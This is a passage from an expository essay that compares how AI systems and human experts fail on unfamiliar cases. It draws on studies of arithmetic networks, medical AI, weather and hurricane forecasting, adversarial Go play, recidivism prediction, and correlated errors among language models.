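2. Add the angles. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two of them with the school formulas cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The total is 450°, which is the same position as 90°.
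3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its own angle and the total. The cosine is 1 when there is no gap. The number 3 is at 90°, so it scores 1.

One clock isn't enough, because 2 and 4 are close behind with scores of 0.87, and a small error could make one of them score highest. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several clocks that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. Suppose a second clock moves 150° per hour. The number 3 scores 1 again, for a total of 2, but 2 and 4 now score −0.87, so their totals drop to zero. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 1 and 5, each with a total of 1.

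The formulas are true for every pair of numbers, so the method has no hard cases. A real network only approximates the sines and cosines, but the right answer scores far enough above the others that small errors don't change the result. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that a similar network with a trigonometric solution got 100% on test sums.

Nanda and colleagues describe how these networks first memorise the training sums, then form the trigonometric method, and finally remove the memorised answers. Memorising sums is the more human of the two processes, since children learn their addition tables that way. But only the trigonometric method works for all sums, including those that aren't in a memorised table.

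Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar process in a full-sized language model, Llama 3.1 8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 back into February. It represents the numbers as positions on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and adds on each circle separately. The researchers could change the model's answer by shifting these positions, although they had to make the shifts many times their natural size.

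How fragile a process is therefore depends on whether the relations it relies on will still hold for new cases, not on how strange it is compared with what people do. The link between an X-ray's border and COVID-19 was an accident of how researchers had collected the images, and it disappeared at the next hospital, whereas the formula for cos(A + B) holds for all angles.

The clock network's task is also easier than a medical system's. The network accepts only a limited set of numbers, so researchers can check every possible sum, but they can't check every possible chest X-ray. A strange process is still a reason for caution in medical systems, because a radiologist's sense of which cases are difficult may be a poor guide to where the system will fail.

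### Do newer models rely less on shortcuts?

Some good evidence suggests that reasoning training helps. In the test by Bedi and colleagues, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 9 and 16 points when the questions were altered, while the other four lost 26 to 38. The test had only 68 questions, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, and the models differed in other ways too. But the reasoning models did best by a wide margin on the altered questions, even though all six models could reason in writing.

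In some model families, larger models seem to lose fewer points when the correct answers are removed from an exam. When Lasik and colleagues did this with the English-language final exam, the smallest Qwen3.5 model lost 48 points, the middle one 41 and the largest 32. In the Llama family, however, Llama 3 8B lost 37 points, while the newer and much larger Llama 3.3 70B lost 68 and ended up with the lower score.

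Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a larger and a smaller model from each of six developers. The larger models led by 10.1 points with the answer options shown and by 13.4 without them, so the smaller models depended more on the options. When only the larger model got a question right, it was less able than usual to reconstruct that question. This suggests that its advantage came from better knowledge or reasoning rather than from having seen more of the questions before. However, the two medically specialised MedGemma models lost the most without options, so specialist training may increase a model's dependence on the exam format.

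Other experiments add material to the question instead of changing the answer options. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by at most about two points. But as its subtitle notes, the average can hide changes in individual answers if about as many become right as become wrong.

Misleading text is much more harmful. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added false medical statements to questions and measured how often they misled the models. With one type of statement, more reasoning reduced the rate at which GPT-5.4 was misled from 39.6% to 36.1%. It raised the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 61.7% to 65.0%. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate rose from 37.5% to 54.0%, even though reasoning improved its accuracy on the unaltered questions. One possible reason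 is that a model that reasons more carefully from what it is told also does so when what it is told is false.

Reasoning may also make models more sensitive to typing errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate with and without its thinking mode on clean text. With keyboard errors added, accuracy in thinking mode fell by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop of any frontier configuration tested. The experiment used only 100 items, so I don't put much weight on the exact figure.

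Letting models look things up and reason in several steps has had similarly mixed results. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) tested this on 169 radiology questions and found that it made a group of models more robust on 45 and less robust on 10. A few of the declines were severe, with many models switching to wrong answers together.

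The best reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 probably depend less on familiar answer patterns than earlier models did. The evidence doesn't show that they have stopped using shortcuts, because the same model can be robust to one kind of change and fragile to another. A larger network doesn't always cope better, either. In the Manhattan experiments, a narrower network trained on random routes had just as good a map as the large one, but it succeeded on 77.5% of the hardest detour rides, compared with 63.1% for the large one, and lost its place about a third as often.

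## Do AI systems lose more than experts on unfamiliar cases?

In medicine, AI systems' performance seems to drop more than clinicians' does when the patients come from a new place. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI systems that hospitals already used or regulators had approved. The studies covered 209,772 patients, and each scored the AI and human practitioners on the same cases. The table separates tests done where developers built the model from tests done elsewhere.

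| Where the patients were | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's home country or city | 82.9% | 77.3% | 5.6 points |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | −2.2 points |
| Fall | 8.8 points | 1.0 point | |

The AI's lead at home is statistically significant (P < 0.001), but its 2.2-point deficit elsewhere is not (P = 0.45). These figures imply a standard error of about 2.9 points for the deficit, so the AI could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points worse to 3 or 4 points better elsewhere. The result therefore doesn't show that the two were equally accurate there.

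The AI's lead of 5.6 points became a deficit of 2.2, a change of 7.8 points. Based on the P values, the standard error of this change is at most about 3.4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. This estimate assumes that the studies are independent, but Chen and colleagues warn that the same model or dataset may appear in several of them.

The two rows of the table come from different studies, so the 8.8-point fall doesn't measure how much any particular system declined when it was used elsewhere. The cases elsewhere might have been harder. The clinicians' scores are a partial check on this, because they judged the same cases as the systems and scored only 1.0 point lower elsewhere. But each place had different clinicians, and an unusually good group could have judged the harder cases.

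The comparison also favors the local doctors. If a model built in Shanghai is tested in Madrid, the scanners and patients are new to it but familiar to the Madrid doctors. To learn whether AI copes worse than experts with unfamiliar cases, researchers would have to test the Shanghai doctors on the Madrid cases too. A Madrid hospital deciding whether to buy the system can ignore this objection, because its own doctors are the alternative.

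Chen and colleagues also point out that an AI system could match local clinicians without being good enough, because clinicians in places with few specialists may be overworked or poorly equipped. Their figures don't show this pattern. In lower-middle-income countries, clinicians scored 82.2% and AI 76.7%, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.48), and only about 5% of the patient groups came from these countries.

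The review's search ended in January 2024, and some of its studies date from the early 2000s. It includes few language models, which learn from much more varied data than a typical scan-reading system. Its results are therefore decent evidence about specialised medical systems of the past two decades but weak evidence about the general-purpose models of 2026.

### Storms missing from the training data

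Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test because researchers can control which storms are in a model's training data. It also bears on one of the exceptions that Dawes, Faust and Meehl allowed, in which an expert uses a well-supported theory to predict an event that has no past rate. Conventional weather models solve equations for the motion of the air, and these equations still apply to a storm stronger than any on record. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather. Both are computer models, so comparing them tests theory against learned relations and gives only indirect evidence about human experts.

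In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues made strong storms unfamiliar to an AI weather model called FourCastNet by leaving them out of its training data. They trained one version on global weather from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every moment when a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above was active anywhere in the world. For a third, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starts and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale.

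All three versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather, weak storms and the paths of strong storms. The two versions trained on strong storms also forecast the strength of the Category 5 storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The version trained without strong storms failed to forecast the strength of the Category 5 storms.

One test storm was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from the first and third versions reached Category 5, while the second version predicted a Category 3 storm. When the researchers started the second version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted the storm would weaken.

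This is better evidence about unfamiliarity than the medical review, because the versions differed only in their training data. It is another case of underspecification, since a test on ordinary weather would have shown no problem with the second version.

However, a kind of storm missing from one region's records may still appear in the model's training data from other regions. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, removing strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. In the region where strong storms had been removed, these versions did much better than the version that had seen no strong storms. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of the fully trained version.

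Training carried over from storms that work in the same way. The second version's training data included plenty of equally low air pressures in storms outside the tropics, but those storms get their energy from a different source, and training on them didn't help.

Even the fully trained version seems to have learned only part of the physics. In a real tropical storm, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards nearly balances the effects of the air's rotation. In FourCastNet's forecasts, this balance did not hold within about 200 km of the storm's centre. So a model can forecast strong storms reasonably well without reproducing one of the main relations that govern them.

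### Record heat, cold and wind

A larger test at first seemed to confirm that AI fails beyond its training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with HRES, a leading physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The study divided the world into a grid and looked for readings in 2020 that broke the local record for that month set between 1979 and 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

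Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The AI models underestimated how extreme these events would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

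Two papers from October 2026 dispute that conclusion because the AI models were trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of the average will look bad on days picked for being extreme. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know two days ahead, the possible temperatures for a day follow a bell curve with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The perfect forecast of the average is 38°C.

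- On about 16% of such days, the temperature passes a record of 40°C. On those days it averages about 41°C, so the forecast is 3°C too low.
- On about 2% of such days, it passes 42°C. On those days it averages about 42.7°C, so the forecast is 4.7°C too low.

The error grows with the margin even though the forecast is as good as possible. HRES avoids much of this problem because it simulates one possible future rather than an average, so it sometimes produces an extreme. Physics-based forecasts have the same weakness when they are averaged. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that HRES also had much smaller errors on records than the average of many runs of the European Centre's own physics model.

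Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by repeating the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the actual weather, had passed the record. HRES still did better. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid in *Beyond the record* (2026) and found that the temperature ranking depended on which dataset they used as the truth. HRES's advantage on the strength of record winds was more persistent.

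A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They scored the probability each ensemble assigned to a record temperature, including on days when no record fell, so that constantly forecasting extremes wouldn't improve an ensemble's score. For heat records forecast three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 21% and 24% better than the physics ensemble's.

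The AI ensembles also missed fewer records completely. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, depending on how far ahead it was forecasting. For the two AI ensembles, the figures were 9–17% and 11–21%.

A simple formula could correct much of the physics ensemble's error. When Wessel and colleagues fitted one to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the share of records it missed fell to 9–16%, about the same as for AI. The corrected ensemble still had worse Brier scores than the AI ensembles.

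These results also depend on what counts as a record. The two standard datasets of global weather contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly did better than the physics ensemble when scored against one dataset, but the results were mixed against the other. Wessel and colleagues therefore scored the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again did better, but by a smaller margin, missing 50–52% of the records compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

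Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year, both at the old records and at thresholds beyond them. The AI ensembles' advantage on heat grew as the threshold rose. For forecasts made two days ahead, their scores were 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble's at the old record, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it (measured by how much each month's extremes vary from year to year).

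Most of the AI ensembles' gain on extreme heat came from days when no extreme heat occurred, so it is weak evidence that they extrapolate well. The physics ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times too often, and the AI ensembles gave fewer false alarms. Only 28 readings passed the higher threshold, and on those, forecasts from Google's WeatherNext 2 were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. WeatherNext 2 did better on extreme cold, with about half the physics ensemble's error on the events that occurred. For wind, the AI ensembles' advantage shrank or disappeared at higher thresholds and in longer-range forecasts.

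These results can be reconciled with FourCastNet's failure. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a new local record may resemble conditions from elsewhere in the model's training data. For example, 40°C broke records in London in July 2022, but the training data of a global model includes many such temperatures from hotter places. FourCastNet failed when Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms everywhere from its training data, and partly recovered when they kept the storms from one ocean.

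Theory therefore has a smaller advantage than the exception described by Dawes, Faust and Meehl would suggest. An event with no past rate in one place may have a well-known rate in similar places, and a model trained on global data can use it. Theory's advantage should be greatest for events unlike anything in the data, but these are so rare that even these very large studies provide little evidence about them.

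### Forecasters and hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts allow a direct comparison between AI systems and human experts. In 2025, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center faced three Category 5 hurricanes in the Atlantic, the second-highest number on record. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that Google DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storms' paths slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The forecasters beat most of the other models. They also predicted rapid strengthening, one of the rarer and more dangerous things a hurricane can do, better than the models did.

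Neither DeepMind's model nor the official forecasters failed badly on Hurricane Melissa, the strongest of these storms, which reached Category 5 before it struck Jamaica. NOAA, the agency that runs the hurricane center, rated DeepMind's path forecasts as equal to or slightly better than the official ones. Four days before landfall, the official forecast of the storm's position was off by only 11 nautical miles.

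DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. Through 6 September, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storms' strength were about as accurate as the forecasters'. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, DeepMind's model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle. Conventional models had first pointed towards Louisiana.

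These storms are new, but they aren't especially unfamiliar. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes training on nearly 5,000 historical storms as well as on global weather. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which Sun and colleagues note are not rare even when the storm is. A system can therefore predict paths well and still have trouble predicting extreme strength.

There is some evidence of that trouble in storm forecasting. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), by Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, compared AI and physics ensembles on storms from 2025. A DeepMind model forecast location better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, but it underestimated peak winds, and the physics ensemble came closer. Local 10 reports a much worse failure by the European Centre's AI model, whose forecasts of strength in the 2025 season were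 less accurate than historical averages. The European Centre has since developed a correction that cut these errors to a third in tests on that season's storms. AI systems can therefore perform very differently on the same storms.

The forecasters in this comparison began using AI models in 2025, so some of their accuracy may come from DeepMind's model. They also avoid abrupt changes from one forecast to the next because officials need stable forecasts to plan evacuations, and Local 10 notes that they accept some loss of accuracy to do this. A fairer test of human skill would record forecasters' predictions before they see any AI output.

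### Cases chosen to make AI fail

In the board game Go, AI systems have lost badly in situations that people can handle. Programs have been able to beat the best human players since 2016. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacking program trained to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played at a superhuman setting.

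The attacker isn't good at Go, and human amateurs can beat it. Its most effective method is to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it's too late to save it. A human expert learned the method and used it to beat top programs without computer help.

Training a program on the positions it gets wrong has had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this approach along with a different type of network and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the ring. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples without learning a general rule for when a ring is in danger.

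A Go program and a person can perform very differently on the same position. The attack on KataGo doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary play, because the attacker searched for positions where KataGo fails. Nobody has run the same kind of search against a human champion, by playing millions of games against one person and keeping whatever works. The comparison can therefore test whether a superhuman program has weaknesses that an amateur lacks, but not whether the program or the person has more weaknesses.

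*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) has a similar bias by design. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some AI model had already got wrong. Even so, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. This is strong evidence that the best current models do not routinely fail at things people find easy.

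The models did less well when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question; the five best averaged 86%. Occasional random errors could produce a score like this. A judge who is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all five versions of a question right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). A person who made occasional careless mistakes would lose points in the same way. To show that models are less consistent than people, researchers would need to test people in the same way.

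Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions. The remaining errors were therefore concentrated in one kind of task that people find easy, so users of these models have reason to be more careful with images.

### People lose ground too

People's judgement can also fail when conditions change, even in simple ways. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would be arrested again within two years. They were right 62% of the time, close to the 65% scored by COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in US courts. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and then varied it, collecting 32,250 predictions from 645 people.

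Dressel and Farid had told people after each prediction whether it was correct. Judges and parole boards rarely get such feedback, so Lin and colleagues withheld it from some participants. This made little difference on the original set of defendants, where people got 62% right without feedback and 64% with it.

The result was very different when the task was to predict arrests for violent crime. Only 11% of the defendants were arrested for a violent crime, compared with 48% for any crime. COMPAS got 89% right, the same score as answering "no" every time. People got 60% right without feedback and 83% with it. They predicted far too many arrests, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were.

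People adjusted poorly to this change in the base rate when they were only told about it, and much better when they could see the results of their predictions. People also did worse than the formulas on two other sets of defendants with lower rates of reoffending, especially without feedback.

People also gained little from extra information. For one set of defendants, Lin and colleagues added ten facts, such as employment and drug use, to the original five. The half of the defendants whom people then rated riskiest included 58% of those who went back to prison, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The corresponding figure was 74% for an existing risk assessment tool and 80% for the researchers' own formula.

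This comparison favours the formulas, for the opposite reason to the one in medicine. Lin and colleagues fitted their own formula to the same kind of data they tested it on, so it already reflected the low rate of reoffending, which was new to the participants. The participants were also laypeople, and a judge who has seen thousands of defendants might have a better sense of how rare violent reoffending is, even without regular feedback.

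Experts also struggle when the rules change. In *Expertise and Intelligent Thinking* (1989), Frensch and Sternberg had experienced and novice bridge players play against a computer that used altered rules. Renaming the suits caused only minor trouble. A deeper change, in which the player of the lowest card rather than the highest started the next round, hurt the experts more than the novices, at least at first. The experts had more to unlearn because they had built their strategy around the old rule.

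Chess players show a related effect. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) briefly showed people a chess position and asked them to reconstruct it. A master remembered far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but the advantage almost vanished when the pieces were placed at random. The master's memory depended on patterns that real games produce, much as a network depends on patterns in its training data.

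The bridge experiment is the closest to a fair test, because everyone faced the same change and the novices showed how hard the new game was for someone with few old habits. An equivalent test in medicine would give an AI system and the clinicians who work alongside it the same unfamiliar scanner or patient group, and follow both for several weeks. The clinicians might do as badly as the AI on the first day, but they could ask a colleague what was different and start to adjust. A system with fixed weights would keep making the same mistakes until someone retrained it.

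## Do AI systems make the same mistakes as experts, and as each other?

An AI system and an expert can lose the same amount of accuracy on unfamiliar cases but get different cases wrong. These differences matter to anyone who wants a second opinion, which helps only when it is right and the first opinion is wrong.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate judges agree on most cases simply because both are usually right. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measure *error consistency*, which is how far two judges are right and wrong on the same cases beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

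κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of cases on which both judges are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. For two judges who are each 90% accurate, the expected share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

Suppose these two judges are both wrong on 2% of cases. Each is then wrong alone on another 8%, and both are right on the remaining 82%. The observed share is 84% (82% + 2%), so κ is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. The table gives κ for other amounts of overlap.

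| Both wrong | Both right | Observed | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1% | 81% | 82% | 0 |
| 2% | 82% | 84% | 0.11 |
| 6% | 86% | 92% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 1 |

Even a κ of 0.11 means that these judges are wrong together twice as often as expected by chance. A κ this small is hard to measure. In a test of 100 cases, one more shared mistake would raise it by another 0.11. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends at least 1,000 cases per judge and accuracies no higher than 90%. It also reports that many of the influential results it rechecked were not statistically reliable.

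A positive κ doesn't show that two judges work alike, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose a fifth of the images in a test are too blurred to read. Each judge guesses on those and gets half of them right, and both judges get all the clear images right. Each is then 90% accurate, and both are wrong on 5% of the images. That gives a κ of 0.44, even though the judges guess independently.

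*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment on 27 independently written versions of a program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Amoei and colleagues add that in breast screening, the lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

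The published figures for the Danish mammograms imply a κ of about 0.5 between the AI and the radiologists on cancers. We would need the κ between two radiologists reading the same films to know whether that is high.

### People's mistakes resemble other people's

Geirhos and colleagues had that kind of baseline for photographs of everyday objects. In one test, they used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and a standard network called ResNet-50. It was no higher between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the visual system of primates. The κ between the two networks was 0.71. CORnet-S therefore made much the same mistakes as ResNet-50, and its mistakes had very little in common with people's.

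Xu and colleagues asked whether such results depend on how hard the pictures are. They put very different distortions, such as blurring and low contrast, on a common scale based on people's accuracy. First they converted the share a of pictures that people got right into ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches out differences near 100%. Then they subtracted the average for undistorted pictures, 2.14 (about 89% correct), and divided by the standard deviation for those pictures, 0.28. A distortion that cut people's accuracy to 50% would have a converted value of 0 and so a score of −2.14/0.28, or −7.6.

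The pictures fell into four groups by score: nearly undistorted, mildly distorted, severely distorted and extreme. People did no better than chance on the extreme pictures, so Xu and colleagues left those out when comparing models with people. They tested 31 models of three kinds: convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of a picture; vision transformers, which relate all parts of a picture to one another; and vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text.

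On mildly distorted pictures, convolutional networks and vision-language models made mistakes more like people's than vision transformers did. On severely distorted pictures, convolutional networks' mistakes were the least like people's, and their κ with people fell almost to zero for heavy blurring and noise. A model that fails like a person on slightly unfamiliar pictures may therefore stop doing so on very unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on clear pictures wasn't a good guide to how humanlike a model's mistakes would be, since vision transformers were typically more accurate than convolutional networks on those pictures but made less humanlike mistakes on mildly distorted ones.

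Overall, no model's mistakes resembled people's mistakes as closely as people's mistakes resembled each other's. Mildly distorted pictures were a partial exception. When a person and a model both got one wrong, several models chose the same wrong object almost as often as a second person did, apparently because some distorted pictures do look like something else. None of the 31 models is a current general-purpose system, so the rankings may be out of date.

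### Seven AI systems and 32 hard cases

*ClinEdge* provides more recent evidence from medicine. It tests seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real patient cases, most of them orthopaedic. Physicians passed only 47 of the 224 answers. In 11 cases, all seven systems failed. On one hip X-ray, for example, they all missed a hidden second fracture. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority of the systems chose the same wrong option.

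Some of this overlap would have happened by chance, because the systems failed so often. With the same pass rates and unrelated errors, all seven would have failed the same case about 6 times out of 32. Pairs of systems got the same verdict on 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% expected by chance, which gives a κ of about 0.23.

The agreement on wrong options is more striking, but the test's design made it more likely. Several of the wrong options were answers that AI systems had given when asked the question without options. The physicians also included a case only if it had a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a dangerous finding that is easy to miss. We therefore can't use the 11 shared failures to estimate how often these systems fail together in ordinary practice.

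Nor do we know whether clinicians would have failed the same cases, because none have taken the test. The team plans to add a group of physicians. (It may also sell evaluations on the 28 cases it has kept private, which gives it an interest in the test being hard.)

*ClinEdge* also shows how comparing answers only as right or wrong can mislead. All seven systems failed the case of a 73-year-old woman with pain in a replaced knee. Most diagnosed a fracture, but some put it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone, and κ counts these different mistakes as agreement.

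Such a comparison can also miss mistakes, as in the case described earlier where every system chose the right option but three had misread the image. The physicians had deliberately paired the image with a misleading history, and the three systems either interpreted it to fit that history or stopped interpreting it independently.

### Mistakes that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of whether language models choose the same wrong answers. It examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

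Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a version of κ that counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because exam writers include wrong options they expect to tempt people. Comparing models with people on the same questions would be more informative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes close to this comparison for forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

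Part of that 0.77 may come from how the paper measures errors. If two forecasters sensibly give an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, both have a large error in the same direction. The human figures also come from a different study. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that asking a second model adds much less than asking a second person.

Shared mistakes also affect the results when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

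### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a patient asks three judges a yes-or-no question and follows the majority. Each judge is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, of cases, and all three are wrong in 0.1³, or 0.1%, so the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, as often as a single judge.

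Between these extremes, the result depends on how the mistakes overlap. If each pair of judges is wrong together on a share b of cases, and all three are wrong on a share t, the majority is wrong on 3b − 2t. For the blurred images that everyone has to guess, b is 5% and t is 2.5%, so the majority is wrong on 10% and voting gains nothing, even though κ is only 0.44. Voting can even do worse than a single judge. If every mistake were shared by exactly two of the three judges, the majority would be wrong on 15% of cases.

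Adding judges may not solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses judges whose answers depend partly on a factor they all share. As the number of judges grows without limit, the majority's error rate falls only to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where α is each judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the scores underlying their answers, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. Dividing by 0.71 gives −1.81, and about 3.5% of the curve lies below that. An unlimited number of these judges would therefore do worse than three with unrelated errors.

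Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

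Adding more similar models would never make the panel worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

Kohli reports that human raters' errors were less correlated. But the "correct" answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed considerably about many items. Some of the models' shared "mistakes" may be different readings of ambiguous sentences.

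Groups of people also lose some of the benefit of voting. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were 67.8% accurate on average. Majority voting raised this to 70.5%, but it would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been unrelated.

### When a person and a model can correct each other

A person may be a better second judge for a model than another model would be. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. When both were wrong, a physician and a model gave the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did. Adding one physician's answers improved every model's results, even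 though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

Those models date from around 2024, and newer ones may leave fewer mistakes for physicians to correct. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested five newer AI systems on 150 invented primary-care cases. All five got the main diagnosis wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case was wrong too. Physicians missed 43% of diagnoses overall, so by chance they would be expected to miss only three or four of the eight.

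These cases may have been unsolvable from the information available. The official diagnosis could also have been wrong in some of them, which is worth checking whenever everyone disagrees with it. The company behind one of the five systems ran the study, but had no obvious reason to exaggerate this overlap.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a simple way to use the differences between people and AI. A person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person decides the cases where they disagree. If all three are 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the final decision is wrong in 2.8% of cases. A majority vote among all three would have the same error rate, but this method needs the second person for only 18% of cases.

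In ten real datasets, this procedure was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, more often than in the ideal example.

The AI's errors in these datasets were related to people's, though. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person was right 71% of the time if the AI was right, but only 47% of the time if the AI was wrong. If people's mistakes had nothing to do with the AI's, the second person should have done at least as well when the AI was wrong, because the first person had got those cases right. The cases the AI got wrong were evidently harder than average for people too.

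The procedure also needs people who are good at the task. In one dataset, people were only 51% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and asking a second person worked less well than giving people the AI's advice with some kinds of explanation.

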